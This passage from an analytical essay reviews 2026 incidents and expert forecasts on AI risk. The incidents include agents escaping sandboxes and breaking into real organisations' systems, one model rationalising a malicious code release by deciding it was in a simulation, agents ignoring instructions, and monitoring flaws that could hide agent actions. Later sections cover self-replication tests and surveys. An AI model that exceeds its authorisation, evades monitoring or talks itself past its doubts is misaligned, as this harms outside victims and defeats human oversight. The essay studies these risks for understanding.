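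On 20 September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access during a training run, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, so *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) linked the pause to such reports. OpenAI later attributed the pause to the incident in the training run. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

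During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents escaped in several ways, and the company fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research separately reported weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

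The pauses are evidence against the strongest version of step 5, that nobody would ever stop. A leading company twice interrupted profitable work, though both pauses were short and the company chose when to end them. OpenAI's procedures after July also required staff to halt an activity if they could not rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes. But California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the September run continued for two hours after the company's systems had detected the escape. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, and no court has yet tested his claims.

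### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs from its own records. It found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The exercises required the models to find a secret hidden on another machine. Their instructions described everything as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company.

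| Model | Damage | What it did when the targets looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Mythos 5 (one run) | Published malicious code that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems | Argued itself back to the view that it was in a simulation |
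| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the code would be wrong if the internet was real. It then concluded that the internet was not real, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. The model had presumably been trained mostly on older text, so the correct date looked like a mistake in a fake environment.

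The earliest break-in happened in April. The two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It later tightened security and paused some training, as summarised in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic considers the breaches closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and says that no model pursued a goal of its own. This reading is reasonable for the research model but less convincing for Opus 4.7. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, and only two runs included the excuse that the company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic also notes that the newest model behaved best, but this could easily be chance, because each model had only one or a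 few runs and the exercise was different each time.

### Unauthorised actions outside hacking tests

An agent has misjudged its limits if it attacks real computers after a company has told it to attack simulated ones. The cases from ordinary research are in some ways more worrying, because nobody had asked for an attack. In a case that became public in September, an OpenAI agent with a research task broke into a national health database in Australia, according to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. The system was a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Because health records are sensitive, an intrusion can harm the people in them even if it changes nothing.

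The US government cases were milder. Agents gathering information found access keys for Department of Education data but collected only public material. Others found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. OpenAI warned the agencies. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Department of Education's website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

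On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia, submitted a federal form after being told not to, and exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying (Cross 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). The tip required no technical skill and did the least damage to any computer, but it came closest to endangering someone, since police might have gone looking for a suspect.

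The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a more systematic count. In 122 test runs, it recorded 19 unsanctioned live actions, meaning real actions that nobody had authorised. At most about 16% of the runs contained such an action, and the share was lower if any run contained more than one. Because these were tests, the figure doesn't measure how often agents overstep in everyday use.

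### How far the incidents support step 4

We know about these cases only because someone looked for them and chose to publish. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the state's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Bonta's complaint says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had made only 27 cases public. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Many of those incidents may have been trivial, and the complaint does not claim that 80 attacks succeeded.

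The selection of cases can also overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the worst ones came from tests that asked models to hack, with the usual safeguards off. OpenAI later repeated the ExploitGym test with the instructions and scaffold from ChatGPT, and found that attempts to compromise its infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI made this measurement itself and wanted the problem solved, but such a large drop is hard to dismiss. It suggests that the danger is concentrated inside AI companies, where staff run the newest models with the fewest restrictions and would use those same models in a self-improvement loop.

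A survey by Salt Security, which sells security software, found that nearly half of security and technology professionals had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an AI agent in the past year. The figure includes unconfirmed suspicions, and the company benefits from concern about AI agents, so the survey is weak evidence about serious incidents.

The independent investigation of the July attack was also narrow. It covered one week, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of the safeguards and the full extent of the damage. The logs missed some activity, and the investigators used AI agents to help read the rest. The Decoder reports that METR has since argued that a full inquiry should establish whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Nobody has answered the second question,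 which matters most for mass harm.

Opinions about the attack differ. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last we get. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI near zero even though his company was the victim, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). His business depends on the free circulation of AI models, but his view doesn't conflict with any of the facts, because we can't estimate the probability of extinction from a break-in by agents trying to pass a test.

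The incidents show that capable agents sometimes exceed their authority while doing ordinary tasks. This happened at two companies, with several models, and in both hacking tests and routine research. There is no evidence that the agents wanted to hurt people, although the argument about misaligned systems does not depend on their wanting to. An agent could cause deaths by disabling a hospital's computers while pursuing an unrelated goal. That would be a serious accident, but far short of mass harm. None of the agents had a way to kill large numbers of people or looked for one.

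### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct route to mass casualties is biological, and the best evidence on it is a randomised trial of people. In summer 2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory tasks resembling parts of the work needed to produce a virus. Some could use language models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

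These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. The trial found no benefit from language models, but a trial of this size would usually fail to show a statistically significant difference even if the models doubled the completion rate. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though these differences could be due to chance.

The result is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, since well over 90% of both groups failed. It also supports the view that practical skill is a barrier. It is much weaker evidence about models in late 2026, which are much better at long tasks and may also be better at working out why an experiment failed. The trial also did not test trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that novices lack and might gain more from advice on a difficult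 design.

### How the developers classify their models

AI companies also classify their own models by how dangerous they would be without safeguards. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model is "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI first applied this classification in July 2025 as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had this ability. In its June 2026 report on Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that without safeguards the model could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for helping to create new kinds of biological or chemical weapons.

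Cyber risk classifications have risen faster. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in February 2026, again as a precaution, and on 1 September classified Astra as its first "Critical" model. Critical roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The public version of Astra refuses advanced requests of this kind.

These classifications are companies' judgements of their own products. A company might set the level too low to avoid costly restrictions, or too high to advertise its model's power. The Hugging Face attack at least makes the cyber classification credible, because agents on a slightly older generation of models found previously unknown flaws in two companies' systems. The biological classifications have no comparable confirmation. They rest mostly on written tests and expert opinion, which cannot measure whether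 someone would succeed in a laboratory.

### Simulated attacks on networks

The UK AI Security Institute tests agents' hacking in simulated networks, where they must complete a long series of connected steps. Models such as GPT-5.6 Sol have become better at sustaining these operations, and OpenAI took the July attack as a sign that the ability carries over to real systems. It does carry over to some real systems, but simulations usually lack defenders who notice an intrusion and respond, as Hugging Face's staff did.

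In September the Institute reported on a test of an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the agent completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they trust) against simulated targets outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. Astra, the newer model, therefore behaved worse by this measure, unlike the newest of Anthropic's three models. But completing such an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have tried more often than it succeeded.

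### Skills for self-replication

An agent that could copy itself to computers outside its developer's control would be much harder to switch off. The Institute has separately tested the skills this requires, including obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights, and keeping the copy running. Success rates rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025.

This is a steep rise, but an agent would need all the skills in the same attempt. With an independent 60% chance of success at each of four stages, it would complete the whole process only about 13% of the time. The tests also took place in controlled environments with simpler security than a leading company would use for its weights. A copy of a frontier model would need many expensive chips, and their owner might notice it running.

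None of the 2026 incidents is known to have involved self-replication. Anthropic says none of its models copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape, and OpenAI's account of what happened in July describes stolen credentials and data but no stolen weights. Copying also differs from self-improvement, because a copy has the same weights and abilities as the original. To become more capable, the copy would have to train a successor or improve its scaffold, using whatever computing power it could buy or steal.

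## Expert surveys and forecasts

Nobody can test in advance whether a future AI system will train its own successor or kill large numbers of people, so estimates of these risks depend heavily on expert judgement. A survey can show how common a worry is among specialists but not whether it is correct, especially when the event has never happened. Its value also depends on whom the researchers asked, how they worded the questions, how many people answered, and how accurate similar forecasts have been.

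A forecast can fit the past well and still fail. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve, N(t) ∝ 1/(t* − t), to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the forecast failed because population growth slowed soon after it was made, for reasons that the earlier data did not contain. The growth equation for AI software gives a curve of the same family when progress accelerates.

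### AI Impacts' surveys

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who published in leading AI journals or conferences in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

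One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The average was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very high figures. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more.

A quarter of respondents put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania concludes from this spread that the field can't agree on anything. He is right that 10% is not a consensus figure, but the answers also make it hard to claim that only a fringe of AI researchers takes the danger seriously.

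The low response rate makes even that conclusion less certain. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, their 51% share of the answers would correspond to about 34% of the people invited. AI Impacts also thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

The wording of a question has a large effect on the answers. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The date was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation, which sounds similar. In the 2023 round, the median estimate was 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, but 10% for the same outcome caused by a failure to control AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people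 answered the two versions, but the result suggests that many had no settled estimate.

AI Impacts has also asked about an argument for an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research, making technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In every round up to 2023, a majority of those asked gave this argument at least "about an even chance" (the middle option) of being broadly right. The question didn't mention harm.

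A smaller survey found similar disagreement. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and a third group said that nobody knew enough to give a figure.

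More than half of the AI researchers questioned in a survey published in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This is evidence about the policy they want, but a person could favour a slowdown while thinking that catastrophe is unlikely.

### Twenty-five interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as if it were the natural consequence of such automation, and the two exceptions disliked the term.

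Participants' willingness to discuss an explosion does not mean they predicted one. In 16 of the interviews, participants doubted that explosive growth would happen because of technical limits, most often a shortage of compute. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to find having the ideas harder. The two rejected NeurIPS papers later supported that expectation.

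The researchers invited 182 people, whom they found through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement and through workshops, recommendations and professional contacts. They deliberately included critics, but people who have written about a danger are more likely to think it serious, so the figure of 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to all AI researchers. For several of the main results, Claude sorted the participants' views into categories, and the researchers did not check whether a second person would have sorted them the same way.

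The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave. Participants at the leading companies said they discussed recursive self-improvement regularly at work and had watched earlier objections fail. Academics were more sceptical, and one said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both groups have incentives that could distort their views, since companies need to impress investors and academics need to impress reviewers. Participants noted that believers tend to leave universities for the companies.

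Most of those who saw a serious risk thought automated research would make other dangers worse. One participant said, "It just speeds up other threat models." Participants could therefore agree that the risk was serious without specifying how people would die.

### Forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute asks specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) for probabilities, and later checks those it can. In its 2022 tournament, it asked separately about extinction and about catastrophe, which it defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period.

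| Median forecast, by 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.1% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |

The specialists gave extinction about eight times the probability that the superforecasters did, and months of discussion did little to reduce the difference. Both groups thought catastrophe, a category that includes extinction, was several times more likely than extinction itself.

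Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the specialists 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI system did so that summer. These errors are a reason to distrust the groups' slow timelines, but they don't show that the risk estimates were too low. The Institute found little relation between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their views about long-term risk.

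In spring 2026 the Institute asked a newer panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a median forecast of an 80% chance that most panellists would agree that AGI existed before 2100. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

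In late spring, the Institute also asked about the chance that AI would kill at least 10% of humanity, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr. Bloomberg called the Institute's surveys the best attempt at an answer it knew of. Bloomberg's summary was that AI would probably not kill everyone, but that the odds were worryingly high.

### Dates for an AI that builds its successor

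Some people close to the AI companies expect much faster progress. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, and about 30% by 2027, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher but has not given a probability of meeting it.

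The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, has repeatedly revised its forecast dates. It became well known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI research escapes human control. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, although he still considered 2027 the most likely single year.

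| Date of forecast | What the group expected |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding about 3–5 years later than its previous model had predicted |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

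The first revision appeared in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The second, in Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), depended partly on Kokotajlo's judgement. He had thought full automation of coding would require an 80% time horizon of three years, but lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. With the horizon doubling every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date for full automation forward by about six months.

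By August the group was looking for other methods. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knew what time horizon would be enough to replace software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers' work, although that measure often relies on engineers' self-reports.

The largest change followed METR's November report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the report to mean that AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times, slightly above the 1.6 left after dividing out the other causes. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November.

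The forecasters count a superhuman AI researcher as having arrived when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They estimated July or September 2027 by extrapolating models' research judgement, late 2027 from Anthropic's automation figures, and mid-2028 from staff members' reports of their own productivity. When they kept only the runs of their older model that matched the new speed-up, the median date was February 2027.

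The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on data from one company. The forecast of February 2027 also assumes that the older model is sound apart from its settings, although that model had given the observed speed-up a very low probability. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration as low as 1.3 times, and an acceleration that low would remove much of the reason for the new dates.

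Other forecasters changed their estimates less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He thought most of the update was overdue, because the companies had been describing faster progress for months.

### The paper of 28 September 2026

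A joint paper by 22 authors has received more attention than most surveys. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Clark. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The paper presents an argument its signatories endorsed, so it is weak evidence of how many other experts agree.

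In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. They argue that "preliminary evidence" suggests this is possible through better software alone. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and say that some "tentative extrapolations" put the automation of months-long projects at mid-2028. They think current productivity gains are still too small to trigger an explosion but are probably approaching the level needed.

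They assess the main obstacles separately:

| Obstacle | Their assessment |
|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Probably not enough to prevent an explosion, on limited data |
| Compute for experiments | Mixed evidence; could prevent one if experiments must grow with the largest training runs |
| Data | Less of a problem where AI can test its own work quickly, as in AI research |
| Tasks that AI can't do | Only indirect evidence that fast automation could overcome this |
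| Long training runs | No direct evidence; a run can take three months or more |

The first assessment uses estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research effort, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. By its calculation, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if the return stayed at these levels and nothing else got in the way. That figure is sensitive to the inputs. In Ord's growth equation, with β at 1 and software efficiency initially tripling each year, progress becomes ten times faster after about 11 months if the return is 1.9, and after about four years if it is 1.2.

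Chan and colleagues describe three dangers: AI abilities that grow faster than society can adapt, the loss of human control, and the concentration of power in a company or state. They write that losing control could "at the extreme" lead to extinction. In the main text, they give no probability for extinction or for an intelligence explosion. They also acknowledge that superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments and supply chains take time. They ask governments to require reports on automation, develop ways to limit its pace, and prepare emergency plans.

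Press accounts emphasised different parts of the paper. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, stressed the need to act early. A Korean report, 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, opened with the possible end of humanity and presented the mid-2028 extrapolation as the researchers' own view that most such projects could be automated within two years. The Korean report makes the paper's conclusions sound more certain than they are.

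### The sceptics

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not take part in the paper, according to HotNews' *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. In *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, published by Alliancy in September 2026, he argues that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks predicting text does not give a system an adequate model of the physical world or the ability to plan in it. If he is right, a loop that improves language models will level off before it produces a system that can do everything people do.

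That objection is stronger against general superintelligence than against automated AI research, which happens mostly on computers. LeCun's view would be harder to defend if language models began designing the new kinds of AI he thinks are needed.

Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away because agents still lacked abilities such as learning continually from experience. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote that programming was being "dramatically refactored", according to Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C.* He had changed his mind about coding agents, but not necessarily about when AGI would arrive. He also thinks the intelligence explosion has been under way for decades, with AI continuing earlier automation. Someone who defines it that way can believe in an intelligence explosion without expecting a sudden break.

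Gary Marcus called *AI 2027* a "work of fiction", according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. In the same article, Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist, argued that AI would need many more practical skills for such a scenario and that real-world inertia would delay complete social change. METR's November report weakens the case against the scenario's early stages, since Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI-driven acceleration is now five months ahead of the scenario. The report does not support the later stages, in which AI deceives world leaders and kills everyone.

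Naam makes the most detailed sceptical case from data. He says that forecasters did what they could when they had only benchmarks, but should now rely on the companies' records of real work, where agents manage much shorter tasks. METR also used internal company data but reached a more worrying conclusion. They could both be right, because Naam measures what an agent can finish reliably by itself, while METR measures how fast people and agents together improve models. If so, a forecast of fast progress would not have to assume that agents can work alone for long.

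### From fast progress to deaths

Much of the disagreement is about definitions, and extends even to whether recursive self-improvement has begun. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started", while Chan and colleagues wrote 15 months later that AI had not reached the threshold. Forecasters also disagree about whether speed-ups compound. Someone who expects research to keep getting harder can accept METR's doubling and still expect AGI decades from now.

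The largest gap is between forecasting what AI will be able to do and forecasting the harm it will cause. Suppose two people both accept Clark's 60% chance of an AI that builds its successor by the end of 2028. One gives such a system a 5% chance of going on to kill most people, and the other gives it 80%. Their estimates of mass death by this route are then 3% and 48%. Clark's 60% is therefore not a forecast of catastrophe, and neither is the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

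People often repeat forecasts of AI progress as if they were forecasts of death. In a January 2026 headline, Antena 3 reported that the end was coming later and that AI would no longer destroy the world soon. Kokotajlo's group had moved its forecast for automated coding to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034, but the new forecast gave no date for the destruction of humanity.

Some experts do forecast harm directly:

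- Hinton said that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.
- Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, as Irving (2026) writes in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*.
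- Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term and warns that most people could die, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). After METR's report he spoke of a possible takeover within 6 to 12 months.

These are serious judgements by people who know the technology well, but there is no record of similar events to check them against. "Loss of control" is also ambiguous. Lifland wrote in November that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee replied that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

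The forecasts also make different assumptions about whether people will slow or restrict AI. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, while a low estimate of extinction risk may assume that governments will restrict AI before it becomes that dangerous. One of Hanania's readers pointed out that such an estimate can't be used to argue against regulation, because the forecaster may have assumed regulation would happen.
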